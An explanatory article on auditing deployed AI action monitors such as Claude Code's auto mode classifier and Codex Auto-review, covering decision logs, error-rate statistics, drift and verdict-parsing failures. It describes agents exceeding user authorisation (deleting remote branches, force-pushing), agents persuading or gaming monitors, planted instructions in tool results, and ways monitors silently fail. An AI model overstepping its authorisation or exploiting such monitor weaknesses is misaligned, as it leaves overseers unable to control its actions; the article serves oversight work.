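# Measuring whether AI action monitors stay calibrated in deployment

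## What action monitors decide and how their decisions go wrong

An action monitor is a model that reads each action an AI agent is about to take, such as running a command, deleting a file or sending data to another machine, and approves or blocks it before it runs. Companies that sell coding agents, programs in which a language model writes software and operates a computer for a user, introduced action monitors to take over reviewing permission requests, which users were approving with less and less attention. Before launch, developers test a monitor and accept it with some known error rate. After launch, it decides on real work, for which nobody supplies the right answers, while its model, its rules and the work itself keep changing. Someone therefore has to use the log of its decisions to measure whether they still meet the standard it passed at launch.

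### One decision and its record

*How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an Anthropic engineering post from March 2026, describes a case from the company's internal incident log. A user asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to "clean up old branches". Branches are parallel versions of a codebase, and can have copies on both the user's machine and a shared server. The agent listed the branches on the server, built a pattern to match the old ones and issued a command to delete them. Anthropic wants its monitor to block the command because the request was vague, the deletion was irreversible, and the user may have meant only the local copies.

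An invented record of that decision, complete enough for someone to check it months later, could look like this:

| Field | Example entry | Why a later check needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The user's request, the agent's earlier commands and the proposed deletion, exactly as the monitor received them | The command alone gives no hint of what the user asked for |
| Raw output | "Yes" from a quick filter, then a page of reasoning that ends in a block | The software may have misread it |
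| Parsed verdict | Block | The software acted on this |
| Default applied | None | A fallback after a failure is no judgement at all |
| Model and prompt version | Claude Sonnet 4.6, policy version 14 | Several monitors may share one log |
| Time | 30 March 2026, 14:02:11 UTC | It places the decision before or after an update |

People are most tempted to save space on the input field. Claude Code users can set limits in conversation, such as "don't push", and the monitor then blocks matching actions. But it rereads the limit from the transcript at every check, and Anthropic warns in the documentation that the limit can be lost when Claude Code condenses a long conversation and drops the message. If that happens, the monitor may approve a push. Relabelling means judging a logged action again without relying on the monitor's verdict. A person who sees the whole conversation when relabelling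 this push will call it dangerous. That judgement becomes the reference label, the answer used to score the verdict, so the monitor's approval counts as wrong. Only the stored input would show that the monitor didn't receive the instruction, and so that a better prompt would not have helped.

The version field also needs to reflect customers' changes to the monitor's prompt. The prompt in Anthropic's March design has a fixed part and three slots that customers can edit: what counts as trusted infrastructure, what to block, and what to exempt. Two organisations with the same software on the same day can therefore run different monitors, and a version number that ignores local edits would not distinguish them.

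Claude Code's standard export falls well short of such a record. According to Anthropic's usage-monitoring documentation, each permission decision produces an event with the time, the tool's name, "accept" or "reject", and a source. The command text appears only if an administrator turns on detailed logging. The event doesn't distinguish between decisions that came from the active permission mode, a user's own allow rule and company policy, because all three have the source value "config". It also has no field for the monitor's raw output or prompt version. A debug file can supply the model's name for reviews that Claude Code requests itself, but an organisation that wants to audit its monitor later would have to arrange to record most of the items in the table above itself.

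### How auto mode and Auto-review reach a verdict

Auto mode is the Claude Code setting in which a second model, which Anthropic calls the classifier, takes the user's place as approver. In the design that Anthropic published in March 2026, a proposed action passes through these steps:

1. Claude Code compares the action with fixed rules. File reads, text searches and other tools that cannot change anything go ahead, and so do commands that match a narrow allow rule of the user's. Rules broad enough to permit arbitrary code, such as "any Python command", lapse while auto mode is on.
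2. Edits to files inside the project folder also go ahead, since the user can review them later in version control.
3. Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project. A fast filter reads the transcript and produces a single token, yes to block or no to allow, under an instruction to err on the side of blocking.
4. A "no" lets the action run. After a "yes", the classifier reads the same input again with an instruction to reason carefully first, and this second answer decides.
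5. A block goes back to the agent with a reason, and the agent looks for a safer route. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, a person has to step in.

The filter is there to save money and time, since most actions pass it and need no reasoning. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's commands, but Claude Code removes the agent's prose and the results its tools returned. Anthropic worried that an agent could persuade the classifier to approve a bad action ("the user implicitly approved this earlier"), or that a hostile web page could plant instructions in a tool result. Without this text, the input sometimes doesn't show where a detail came from. If the agent cancels a computing job that the user never named, for example, the classifier cannot determine whether the agent looked the job up or made it up. According to the current documentation, the input now also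 includes the project's standing instructions and, before commands that would discard unsaved work, a report on whether any such work exists.

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, works in a sandbox, a restricted area of the computer with limits on which files it can change and whether it can use the network. It needs no permission to act inside the sandbox, but must request permission to act outside it. When Auto-review is on, these requests go to a separate reviewer agent instead of the user. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, a page of the Codex documentation, the reviewer gets a compact transcript and the exact request, can run read-only checks if it lacks context (it rarely does), and returns a decision with a rationale. After a denial, Codex tells the main agent not to attempt a workaround, and to either find a materially safer path or stop and ask. The agent's turn ends after three denials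 in a row, or ten within the last fifty reviews.

The reviewer's transcript normally includes the agent's visible updates and the relevant tool results, both of which Anthropic removes. Both designs leave out the main agent's private reasoning. Someone relabeling decisions from the two products would therefore see quite different evidence. The monitors are also open to different mistakes, because Auto-review has more context to judge by and more text that could mislead it. Codex keeps the transcripts of review sessions on the user's machine by default, which gives an auditor more to start from than a bare accept or reject.

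Most agent actions never reach either monitor. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) give an illustrative snapshot of use inside OpenAI in which 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed in the sandbox and 720 went to review. They add that a model that hid its intentions could do harm inside the sandbox, where Auto-review would not review its actions. In auto mode, the fixed rules also settle most actions before the classifier runs. A log of verdicts therefore covers only the reviewed actions and does not show errors in the sandbox limits or the allow rules.

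Both products are less than a year old. Auto mode was released on 24 March 2026 (Willison, 2026, *Auto mode for Claude Code*), first to Team customers as a research preview (Anthropic, *Auto mode for Claude Code*). Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode from 14 August, and Hall (2026), in *PSA*, reported the switch that day. An October update to the announcement extended the default to new sessions in most Claude apps on those plans, with rollout due the following week. According to Anthropic, interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor now start in auto mode on every plan in recent versions of Claude Code, but scripted runs and organisations with its health-data configuration still start with manual approval.

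Auto-review came out in late April 2026. Trębacz and colleagues reported that by the end of that month it accounted for a majority of Codex Desktop's token use within OpenAI, with GPT-5.4 Thinking as the reviewer. Outside the company, users had to opt in, as OpenAI's May 2026 documentation lists the user as the default reviewer. OpenAI released a new version around the start of August, so some details of the April description may be out of date. Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, also has a monitor called Auto-review. Gomes and McPeak write in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that it is the default for new users.

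### Counting the errors

Every reviewed action has a verdict, approve or block, and a truth, dangerous or safe. Crossing the two gives four cells. The numbers here are invented, for a monitor that reviewed 100,000 actions:

| | Truly dangerous | Truly safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor blocked | 170 | 499 | 669 |
| Monitor approved | 30 | 99,301 | 99,331 |
| Total | 200 | 99,800 | 100,000 |

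The base rate is the share of all proposed actions that are truly dangerous, here 200 / 100,000 = 0.2% if every proposed action went to review. The miss rate, or false-negative rate, is the share of dangerous actions that the monitor approved: 30 / 200 = 15%. The false-block rate, or false-positive rate, is the share of safe actions that it blocked: 499 / 99,800 = 0.5%. The approval rate is the share of all reviewed actions that it approved, rightly or wrongly: 99,331 / 100,000, or about 99.3%. With *b* for the base rate, *m* for the miss rate and *f* for the false-block rate, the approval rate is

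*b* × *m* + (1 − *b*) × (1 − *f*).

An unlabelled log contains only the right-hand column. The four inner cells have to come from relabelling or from test actions with known answers.

It is easy to confuse the share of approvals that were dangerous with the share of dangerous actions that were approved. Only 30 of the 99,331 approvals in the table were dangerous, about one in 3,300, and a product manager could truthfully quote that figure. Yet the same monitor approved 15% of the dangerous actions it reviewed. The first figure is tiny mostly because dangerous actions are rare. Even if the monitor had blocked nothing, the figure would be one in 500, which would still look respectable.

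The miss rate and base rate also depend on whether unreviewed actions are counted. Suppose the agents proposed another 900,000 actions that were allowed without review under fixed rules, and 20 of those were dangerous. The monitor's miss rate is still 15%, but 50 of the 220 dangerous actions ran, which is 23%. The base rate across all proposed actions drops to 0.022%. Which miss rate to report depends on whether the question is about the monitor or the whole system around it.

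A two-stage design like auto mode's splits the cells further. Suppose the fast filter passes 10 of the 200 dangerous actions and flags the other 190, and the reasoning stage then clears 20 of those, which accounts for the 30 misses. Suppose the filter also flags 9,980 safe actions and the reasoning stage blocks 499 of them. The reasoning stage only handles what the filter flagged, so it can remove false blocks and add misses, but it can't catch a dangerous action that the filter passed. An auditor has written reasoning to study for 20 of the misses, but only a single "no" for the other 10.

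All of these rates are estimates once they rest on a sample, and a confidence interval expresses how far chance alone could have moved them. A 95% confidence interval is a range produced by a method that, over many repeated samples, would contain the true value about 95% of the time. If a team finds 200 dangerous actions in a random sample of the log and the monitor approved 30 of them, the usual approximation is

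0.15 ± 1.96 × √(0.15 × 0.85 / 200),

or roughly 10% to 20%. If the team finds only 20 dangerous actions, of which the monitor approved 3, the estimate is again 15%, but this formula now gives a lower limit below zero, which is impossible. The Wilson interval, an alternative that behaves better in small samples, runs from about 5% to 36%. A monitor accepted at a 10% miss rate could be performing exactly as agreed, or three times worse, and those 20 cases could not settle it. The interval also covers sampling luck only. Wrong reference labels, or a sample that leaves out the risky commands, can put the whole range in the wrong place.

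### Two meanings of "calibrated"

In the everyday engineering sense, a monitor is calibrated if it still makes errors at the rates its owners accepted at launch. Checking this requires a written record of those rates. A monitor accepted with a 15% miss rate is calibrated if that rate is still 15%, even though it may be a poor monitor.

Statisticians use "calibrated" in a different sense. To them, a monitor that gives risk scores is calibrated if the scores match how often actions are dangerous, so that about 10% of the actions it scored as 10% risky prove dangerous.

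A monitor can have either one without the other. A monitor that assigns every action in the table above a risk of 0.2% has scores that match the frequencies perfectly, but it cannot distinguish a file search from a mass deletion. If a monitor's scores are all twice as high as they should be, it can still make errors at the accepted rates for years, provided its owners set the blocking threshold with that in mind. Auto mode and Auto-review output decisions to approve or block, so the comparison with launch is the one that matters for their logs. Score calibration matters when a monitor outputs a probability and someone plans to move the threshold or send everything above a certain score to a person.

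### Three ways to go wrong

An unreadable verdict is monitor output that is missing, late or malformed, so the software applies a default instead. For example, some companies route Claude Code's traffic through their own gateway. According to Anthropic, if the gateway cuts a response short before the review result arrives, Claude Code denies the action, even though the monitor may well have approved it. Anyone who counts that denial as a block will conclude that the monitor has become stricter, when the gateway caused the denial. Codex reports timeouts separately from denials, which avoids this confusion as long as the log also keeps them separate.

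A monitor is biased toward approval if it tends to approve doubtful cases more often than the accepted threshold allows. In an example from Anthropic, a user asks an agent to "clean up the PR", meaning a pull request, a set of proposed changes waiting for others to accept it. The agent decides to force-push, which overwrites the history on the server. The classifier correctly identifies the force-push as dangerous but treats the user's request as consent, although the user never mentioned overwriting anything. Anthropic found the same combination of recognised danger and misread consent in most of the misses it examined, and could not fix it by rewording the prompt without losing more than it gained. A single approval of this sort is weak evidence of bias, since any monitor with an accepted miss rate above zero will produce some. Stronger evidence would be more of these approvals among the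 doubtful cases than the threshold allows.

Drift is a change over time in the error rates, and it has three possible sources.

The model that runs a monitor can change after its error rates are measured. Auto mode's classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 in March 2026, and by November the default was Claude Sonnet 5. Customers can now also choose another model, and Claude Code falls back to a different one where Sonnet 5 is unavailable. A newer model may well make fewer errors overall, but the March error rates were measured on Sonnet 4.6.

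The traffic a monitor reviews can change even if the monitor doesn't. Anthropic measured its classifier's false-block rate in March on its own employees' work. Since August, the classifier has also handled subscribers who never opted in, and whose requests may be vaguer or otherwise different. A software update can have a smaller, less obvious effect. Until Claude Code version 2.1.236, a user's allow rule could let every command from one shell-running tool skip the classifier. The update sent those commands to review, which would shift the mix of actions in the log even if the users, their requests and the classifier stayed the same.

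The labelling standard can change too. In March, Anthropic listed pushing directly to the main branch among the things auto mode blocks. The November 2026 documentation allows pushes to any branch of the repository in use, including main, as long as the content breaks no other rule. An approved push to main can therefore be a miss under the March standard but a correct approval under the November one. Cursor had the same problem while building its monitor. Gomes and McPeak write that when the team changed the categories of behaviour the monitor should recognise, it had to relabel or rebuild its test set, which included 6,122 labelled rows from internal sessions, to avoid grading the current monitor against abandoned rules. Anyone comparing a March log with a November one likewise needs to label both under a single standard before attributing a difference in the miss rate to a change in the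 monitor or its traffic.

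## What the logs show before anyone relabels them

The quickest way to compare a March log with a November one is to compute the share of reviewed actions that the monitor blocked in each. This requires no labels. Companies have published several such rates for their own products.

### Published approval and block rates

| Source | Who decided | What the rate counts | Rate | Denominator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
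| Anthropic, March 2026 | Claude Code users | Permission prompts approved | 93% | Not given |
| Anthropic, August 2026 | Claude Code users | Permission prompts approved | 97% | Not given |
| Trębacz and colleagues, April 2026 | Codex Auto-review | Requests approved, illustrative snapshot | 99.0% | 713 of 720 |
| Trębacz and colleagues, April 2026 | Codex Auto-review | Requests to leave the sandbox approved, March 2026 sample | 99.1% | Not given |
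| Gomes and McPeak, by June 2026 | Cursor's classifier | Reviewed actions blocked | About 4% | Not given |

The 97% approval rate is weak evidence that many people approve prompts by reflex, though Anthropic reads it that way and may well be right. If 0.2% of prompts concerned dangerous commands, a perfectly attentive user who rejected only those would approve 99.8%. Anthropic also points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code shows them, but people also reject plans for reasons unrelated to danger, such as wanting a different design. An experiment with planted commands gives much better evidence that people approve dangerous ones.

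The mix of prompts changed between March and August, so the rise from 93% to 97% doesn't establish that users grew more careless either. By June, 49.5% of active command-line users had written an allow rule for shell commands, so those users no longer saw prompts for matching commands. Users who switched to auto mode also dropped out of the count for most actions.

In OpenAI's snapshot, Codex found a safer route after 4 of the 7 denials and stopped to ask the user after the other 3. Those 7 denials are 1% of the reviewed requests but only 0.07% of all 10,000 actions, so approval rates of 99% and 99.93% can describe the same behaviour. Trębacz and colleagues got the 99.1% figure by comparing Auto-review's decisions with requests that users had approved. The remaining 0.9% were false blocks if all of those requests were safe, but some were correct blocks if users had approved dangerous ones.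 OpenAI treats the figure as a measure of usability. It tests safety separately, on synthetic cases, because dangerous actions are too rare in its own traffic.

Each product sends a different selection of actions to review, so Cursor's 4% block rate doesn't show that its classifier is stricter than Auto-review. A classifier that receives only the difficult cases will block a larger share of them. Gomes and McPeak add that some enterprise customers had previously seen roughly 40% of actions blocked. Without labels, we can't tell whether a fall from 40% to 4% would mean fewer false blocks, fewer correct ones or both.

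Some published rates are per session rather than per action. Anthropic says about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a customer, have included a denial since mid-May, and calls this evidence that auto mode is "doing real work without slowing legitimate tasks". The figure can't support that claim, because all of those denials could have been false blocks. It also depends on session length. If blocks were independent, a monitor that blocks 0.5% of actions would block at least one action in 10% of sessions if each session had about 21 reviewed actions. At a 4% block rate, three actions would be enough.

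### One equation, three unknowns

The block rate is 1 minus the approval rate. With *b* again for the base rate (here among reviewed actions only), *m* for the miss rate and *f* for the false-block rate, that gives

block rate = *b* × (1 − *m*) + (1 − *b*) × *f*.

In March, Anthropic measured a false-block rate of 0.4% on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees. On 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user authorised, it measured a miss rate of 17%. No operator in the table has published a base rate, so take 0.2% as an assumption. The block rate is then

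0.002 × 0.83 + 0.998 × 0.004 = 0.565%.

Now suppose the monitor deteriorates until it misses half of all dangerous actions. The block rate becomes

0.002 × 0.50 + 0.998 × 0.004 = 0.499%.

The number of dangerous actions that run has nearly tripled, from 34 to 100 per 100,000 reviewed, while the block rate has fallen by less than a tenth of a percentage point. In a week with 10,000 reviewed actions, the expected number of blocks would fall from about 57 to 50, which is about as much as a count of that size varies by chance.

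With a larger log the drop would stand out, but its cause would still be unknown:

| What happened | Base rate | Miss rate | False-block rate | Block rate | Dangerous actions approved per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | 0.2% | 17% | 0.4% | 0.565% | 34 |
| Monitor misses more | 0.2% | 50% | 0.4% | 0.499% | 100 |
| Monitor makes fewer false blocks | 0.2% | 17% | 0.334% | 0.499% | 34 |
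| Agents propose fewer dangerous actions | 0.12% | 17% | 0.4% | 0.499% | 20 |
| Monitor misses more and agents get riskier | 0.333% | 50% | 0.4% | 0.565% | 167 |

Three of these rows have the same block rate, 0.499%, but one has a worse monitor, one has a better monitor and one has better-behaved agents. In the last row, the block rate is the same as at launch, but almost five times as many dangerous actions get through. The block rate alone can't determine three unknowns, and a longer log only makes the estimate of that rate more precise.

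False blocks can't outnumber the blocks in the log, so if dangerous actions are rare among those reviewed, the false-block rate can't be much higher than the block rate. On that assumption, Cursor's classifier wrongly blocks at most about 4% of the safe actions it reviews. The log sets no similar limit on the miss rate, because a monitor that blocks 0.5% of actions could be catching every dangerous one or none of them.

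### Recovering the base rate from known error rates

Epidemiologists face the same equation when a screening test produces false positives and misses some cases. In 1978 Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published what became the standard correction, which solves it for the base rate. With *r* for the observed block rate,

*b* = (*r* − *f*) / (1 − *m* − *f*).

With the launch numbers, this is (0.565% − 0.4%) / 0.826, which returns the 0.2% that went in.

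Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply the correction to AI judges, models that grade other models' answers. A judge's raw score is the share of answers it marks correct, and that differs from the true share for the same reason that a block rate differs from a base rate. They estimate the judge's two error rates on a set of answers that people have also labelled, then carry the uncertainty of those estimates into the result. In the monitor's terms, with *n* logged decisions, *n*₀ labelled safe actions and *n*₁ labelled dangerous ones, the 95% interval is approximately

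*b* ± 1.96 × √[ *r*(1 − *r*)/*n* + (1 − *b*)² × *f*(1 − *f*)/*n*₀ + *b*² × *m*(1 − *m*)/*n*₁ ] / (1 − *m* − *f*).

The full version also makes small adjustments to each rate and to the centre of the interval, which help when samples are small.

A few hundred labels can be enough to estimate accuracy from a judge's grades. Lee and colleagues simulated a judge that recognised 90% of correct answers and 70% of incorrect ones, with 1,000 answers to grade and 200 labelled ones. Over 10,000 repetitions, their interval contained the true accuracy about 95% of the time, while an interval around the raw score almost never did, except at a few values of the true accuracy. If the same judge graded an unlimited number of answers and marked 30% correct, about 200 labels would bring the interval's total width under 10 percentage points. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with a pilot of about 10 correct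 and 10 incorrect answers, then dividing the remaining labels according to how much uncertainty each error rate contributes.

A monitor is a much harder case because dangerous actions are so rare. With 200 labels split evenly between safe and dangerous actions, the interval around the 0.2% base rate would be about ±1.5 percentage points, which is too wide to be useful. Even with 100,000 logged decisions and test sets as large as Anthropic's, the interval runs from about 0.04% to 0.36%. About 86% of the variance in that estimate comes from the false-block rate, although Anthropic measured it on 10,000 actions and the miss rate on only 52. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem at Pinterest, where a model labels samples of content for rule violations. When 0.1% of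 content breaks a rule, a false-positive rate of 0.1% makes about half of the detected violations false. In the monitor example, about 70% of the blocks are false.

Labelling a random sample by hand can give a better estimate of the base rate than correcting the monitor's verdicts with the same number of labels. Lee and colleagues work out when correcting a judge's verdicts is the better method. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes between pairs of model answers, met the condition, and neither does the example monitor. For the same number of labels, a direct estimate from a random sample of its log would have about a third of the variance of the corrected estimate.

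A more basic problem with this method is that the correction needs the miss rate to calculate the base rate, and the miss rate is what someone checking a monitor is unsure about.

### When the error rates change

Lee and colleagues show that the correction stays unbiased under distribution shift, when the cases being measured differ from the labelled ones. That would be useful for a monitor whose traffic keeps changing. In their simulation, half of the answers to be graded were correct, while the share of correct answers in the labelled set ranged from 25% to 75%. The correction remained accurate throughout, unlike the alternatives they compared. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) tested the claim separately on 9,999 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena. The correction's average bias stayed below 0.7 percentage points, while the bias of the paper's own method reached 14 points.

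But both tests changed only the proportion of correct answers or winning responses. The judge's error rates stayed the same, an assumption that Lee and colleagues state and justify by the usual practice of keeping the same judge and prompt. For a monitor, the equivalent claim is that the correction still works when agents propose dangerous actions more or less often, provided that the miss rate and false-block rate don't change. A check after launch can't assume that those rates are unchanged, because it is supposed to establish whether they are.

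In the example, the miss rate rises to 50% and the block rate falls to 0.499%, but the analyst still corrects for the old miss rate of 17% and gets a base rate of 0.12%. The analyst then reports that agents are proposing 40% fewer dangerous actions, when the monitor is actually missing more of them.

The miss rate can also change while the monitor stays the same, because it is an average over different kinds of danger. Anthropic's classifier missed 17% of the real overeager actions but only 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out. If dangerous traffic were split evenly between the two, the overall miss rate would be about 11%, and it would rise to 17% if the attempts to send data out stopped. Dobi and colleagues address this by estimating their labeller's error rates from human labels on a random subset of the daily sample, so that the error rates reflect the same mix of content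 as the measurement.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, examines how wrong estimates can be when one set of labels is used for two populations. He summarises a judge's quality by Youden's *J*, which for a monitor is 1 − *m* − *f*, the denominator of the correction. *J* is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. The correction divides any mismatch in the error rates by *J*, so a weak judge magnifies the mismatch.

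His worst case compares two language models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, on biology questions. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 percentage points higher. But when one shared set of labels was used to correct both models' scores, Gemma came out 33 points behind with one judge and 22 points behind with the other, and both 95% intervals excluded zero. The judges were far worse at grading Gemma's answers (*J* of 0.09 and 0.18) than Qwen's (0.38 and 0.53). Using separate labels for each model removed the false confidence but left intervals around 100 points wide. On maths questions, the difference in *J* was small enough to be chance, yet the shared correction still produced a confident gap of 6 to 9 points between models that were practically tied.

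Applying launch error rates to a later month's log is the same shortcut. On Anthropic's March figures, auto mode has a *J* of about 0.83, so the kind of weakness Fiedler found in biology is probably not the main concern. The main concern is that *J* may have changed by November, and checking this requires labels from November. Even well-matched labels may be too few. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) reports a corrected difference between two test conditions with an interval from −14.6 to +19.7 points after accounting for uncertainty in the error rates. PPI++, the method that performed best in Fiedler's tests, starts from labels on the system under study and uses the judge's verdicts to make the estimate more precise. He notes that *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) also found it more efficient than Rogan–Gladen for yes-or-no judgements.

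If a monitor blocks nothing, the correction formula gives zero or a negative number, whatever the true rate is. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an automatic quality gate on an agent that takes food and drink orders. The gate failed none of 100 test conversations, in which human review confirmed 23 distinct defects. A negative result can still be informative. If a monitor's block rate fell to 0.3%, below the 0.4% false-block rate from launch, and the log was long enough to rule out chance, the launch figure could no longer be right for that traffic.

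### Log signals that justify a closer look

Raw logs are still useful for choosing what to relabel. In a two-stage monitor, a good place to start is where the stages disagree. Anthropic's fast filter alone wrongly flagged 8.5% of safe actions and missed 6.6% of the dangerous ones, against 0.4% and 17% for the whole pipeline. At a base rate of 0.2%, these rates imply the following for every 100,000 reviewed actions:

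| Path through the monitor | Actions | Dangerous | Roughly one in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter passes the action | 91,330 | 13 | 6,900 |
| Filter flags it, reasoning stage clears it | 8,105 | 21 | 390 |

A reviewer who samples from the cleared flags will find dangerous approvals about 18 times as often as one who samples from the actions the filter passed. The exact ratio is uncertain because the miss rates are based on 52 cases. Reviewers also need to sample the actions the filter passed, since that larger group contains 13 of the 34 misses. The reasoning stage clears about 95% of the safe actions that the filter flags, so disagreement between the two stages doesn't by itself indicate a problem.

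A monitor can also give different verdicts on the same case. While testing Cursor's classifier, Gomes and McPeak ran the same cases repeatedly and found that mixed verdicts, such as six approvals and four blocks, usually meant the policy or prompt was underspecified. An operator that stores full inputs could run the same test on logged actions. It should also compare the monitor's raw output with the verdict the software recorded, which can expose malformed output. In a set of 220 conversations, Zhang and colleagues found that the AI judge had noted a suspected bug in 125, but the gate had failed none of them because it reacted only to crashes and fixed checks, not to the judge's opinion.

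User overrides are evidence of false blocks. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, Claude Code users can open a list of recently blocked actions and approve one for the agent to retry. Codex has a similar list, and OpenAI says the retry goes through Auto-review again, with the user's approval included as context. The log can therefore contain two verdicts on one action, which an auditor should pair before counting. An override doesn't prove that the block was wrong, because the user may be mistaken. Overrides also don't help find misses, because an action the monitor approves runs without giving anyone a reason to object.

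Repeated denials are worth reading one session at a time. If blocks were independent and hit 0.565% of actions, three in a row would happen about once in five million tries, so an agent that gets three in a row is almost certainly trying variations on the same thing. Anthropic says that repeated blocks usually mean the classifier lacks context about the user's infrastructure, which would make them false blocks. They could also come from an agent looking for a way around the monitor, and Trębacz and colleagues watch for attempts to game Auto-review. Either way, a single session can add a dozen blocks to a weekly total. This is more likely in Claude Code's non-interactive runs, which can continue after reaching the limit because there may be nobody to ask.

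Sudden steps in the block rate are easiest to interpret when they coincide with a version change. Anthropic ties several default block rules to particular releases of Claude Code. Version 2.1.257 began blocking requests for credentials from a cloud machine's metadata service, and version 2.1.261 added a rule about links that carry shared content in the address. From version 2.1.271, some sessions also began to get their verdicts from Anthropic's servers instead of from separate classifier requests. An operator should therefore plot the block rate by software version, classifier model and matched rule, which Claude Code names in most denials, as well as by date. Control charts can help separate a real step from noise. When Dobi and colleagues get an alert at Pinterest, they relabel the same sampled items and send the most influential detections to experts before they accept that anything has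 changed. For an action monitor, that would mean relabelling both approvals and blocks from before and after the step. An update that leaves the block rate flat needs the same check, because the miss rate could have tripled with almost no effect on the block rate.

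## Verdicts the software cannot read

An update can also change the block rate without changing the monitor's judgement. The monitor produces text, and other software must find a decision in it and act on that decision. If the software finds no decision, or the wrong one, the log records a verdict that the monitor never gave.

### From model output to enforced decision

The software first assembles the monitor's input and may shorten it. *Add guardian approval MVP (#13692)*, a change to Codex's open-source code, introduced an early version of Auto-review under the name "guardian". That version truncated long transcript entries and long proposed actions, leaving a marker where text was missing. A reviewer that works this way can return a readable verdict on a command without having received the end of it.

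A monitor can fail to give a verdict because its service times out, its answer hits a length limit before reaching the verdict, or the model refuses. In *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* (2025), language models had to call a person's behaviour good or bad, and many of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answers were unusable because it declined to judge. Refusals are especially worrying in a monitor because the content that triggers them is probably more dangerous than average.

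A parser, the code that looks for a label in the monitor's answer, can fail if the answer contains extra text, a missing bracket or an unexpected label. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) kept only models that returned valid JSON, a structured data format, in at least 90% of responses, which reduced the number of models from 37 to 30. One leading model left off closing brackets or added stray spaces, so the researchers made their parser more tolerant to keep it in the study. A 90% standard would be far too low for a monitor. If 0.2% of actions were dangerous, it would allow 50 unreadable verdicts for every dangerous action.

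The software must also interpret the label correctly. In auto mode's fast filter, "yes" means block, but in answer to "Is this action safe?", "yes" means approve. If a team rewrites the question this way and keeps the old parser, the software reverses every verdict. With a single-stage monitor, the block rate would jump above 99% and someone would notice within minutes.

In a two-stage monitor, a reversed filter could be much harder to spot. At the filter error rates Anthropic published and the same 0.2% base rate, the filter flags 8,670 of every 100,000 reviewed actions, including 187 of the 200 dangerous ones. If its verdicts were reversed, those 8,670 would run without further review. The other 91,330 would go to the reasoning stage, which would clear most of them because they are safe. At least 93% of dangerous actions would run, while the block rate could look normal. The clearest symptom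 might be higher compute costs, since the slow stage would handle 91% of actions instead of 9%.

Even a correctly read verdict may not take effect. *No Decision Without a Record* (2026) describes a system that checks agents' tool calls against a policy and has an "observe" mode for testing policies. When the policy denies a call in that mode, the log records a decision of "deny" and an effective decision of "allow", and the call runs. Anyone who counts blocked calls using only the first field will include calls that ran.

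### Visible errors and silent misreadings

A parse error is visible if the software detects that it has no verdict. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) measured how often AI judges give different verdicts on the same case. In its pilot, about 24% of one judge's text verdicts failed to parse because of a bug in generating the replies, while almost none of the other judge's failed. In the main study, a schema forced each judge to answer in a fixed structure, and at least 99.8% of verdicts were valid for every judge and test. A 0.2% failure rate would still produce as many unreadable verdicts as there are dangerous actions in the running example.

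Silent misreadings are worse because every verdict looks valid. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026), an AI judge graded answers as CORRECT, INCORRECT, RETRACTED or UNCLEAR. The parser searched for "CORRECT" first, found it inside "INCORRECT", and so counted every wrong answer as right. The resulting tally of 190 correct, none incorrect and 10 retracted exposed the bug, because the researchers had seen the small model give wrong answers. The same mistake could happen with a monitor whose labels are "safe" and "unsafe", and actions it had labelled unsafe would then be approved.

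*Unread or Unenforced?* (2026) found another version of the problem in content guards, which are models that screen text. The researchers took each verdict from the probabilities the guard assigned to its two labels at one position in the output. One guard produced two line breaks before its verdict, so they read the wrong position and measured a block rate of zero for a guard that blocks almost everything. They now also report the two labels' combined probability and treat a total well below one as a format failure.

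A schema prevents malformed output, but it can't guarantee that the content is useful or that the software interprets it correctly. *Evaluating Non-English Developer Support in Machine Learning for Software Engineering* (2026) found AI judges that returned valid but empty JSON. If a monitor's software treats a missing "block" field as permission, it will approve an action whenever the reply is empty.

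### What happens to the action

When software can't read a monitor's verdict, it can approve the action, block it, query the monitor again or refer the action to a person. *PolicyGuard* (2026) is a guard that checks prompts to coding agents for confidential data. It blocks the prompt if the check fails for any reason, including a timeout, which is 10 seconds by default. The stated reason is that a leak is irreversible, while a false alarm only inconveniences a developer. In *No Decision Without a Record*, the system's default is to run the call if the policy service doesn't respond and write a gap marker to a local journal. The documentation recommends blocking for any agent role meant to enforce policy, but an operator has to turn that on.

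To see how each rule affects the measured rates, suppose the monitor returns 100,000 readable verdicts at the launch rates used earlier, approving 34 of 200 dangerous actions and blocking 399 of 99,800 safe ones. Suppose it also returns 500 unreadable verdicts, 15 of them on dangerous actions.

| Rule for the 500 | Miss rate | False-block rate | Block rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | 22.8% | 0.40% | 0.56% |
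| Block | 15.8% | 0.88% | 1.06% |
| Retry until readable, with the usual error rates | 17.0% | 0.40% | 0.58% |
| Ask a person, who approves all the safe ones | 15.8% to 22.8% | 0.40% | 0.56% to 0.58% |
| Leave out of the count | 17.0% | 0.40% | 0.57% |

The monitor's judgement is the same in every row. Blocking by default makes that judgement look better than it is, because the miss rate counts 15 dangerous actions as caught when they were blocked only because their verdicts were unreadable. It also more than doubles the false-block rate. The retry row probably overstates the monitor's performance, since actions that produced unreadable output once may also be harder to judge.

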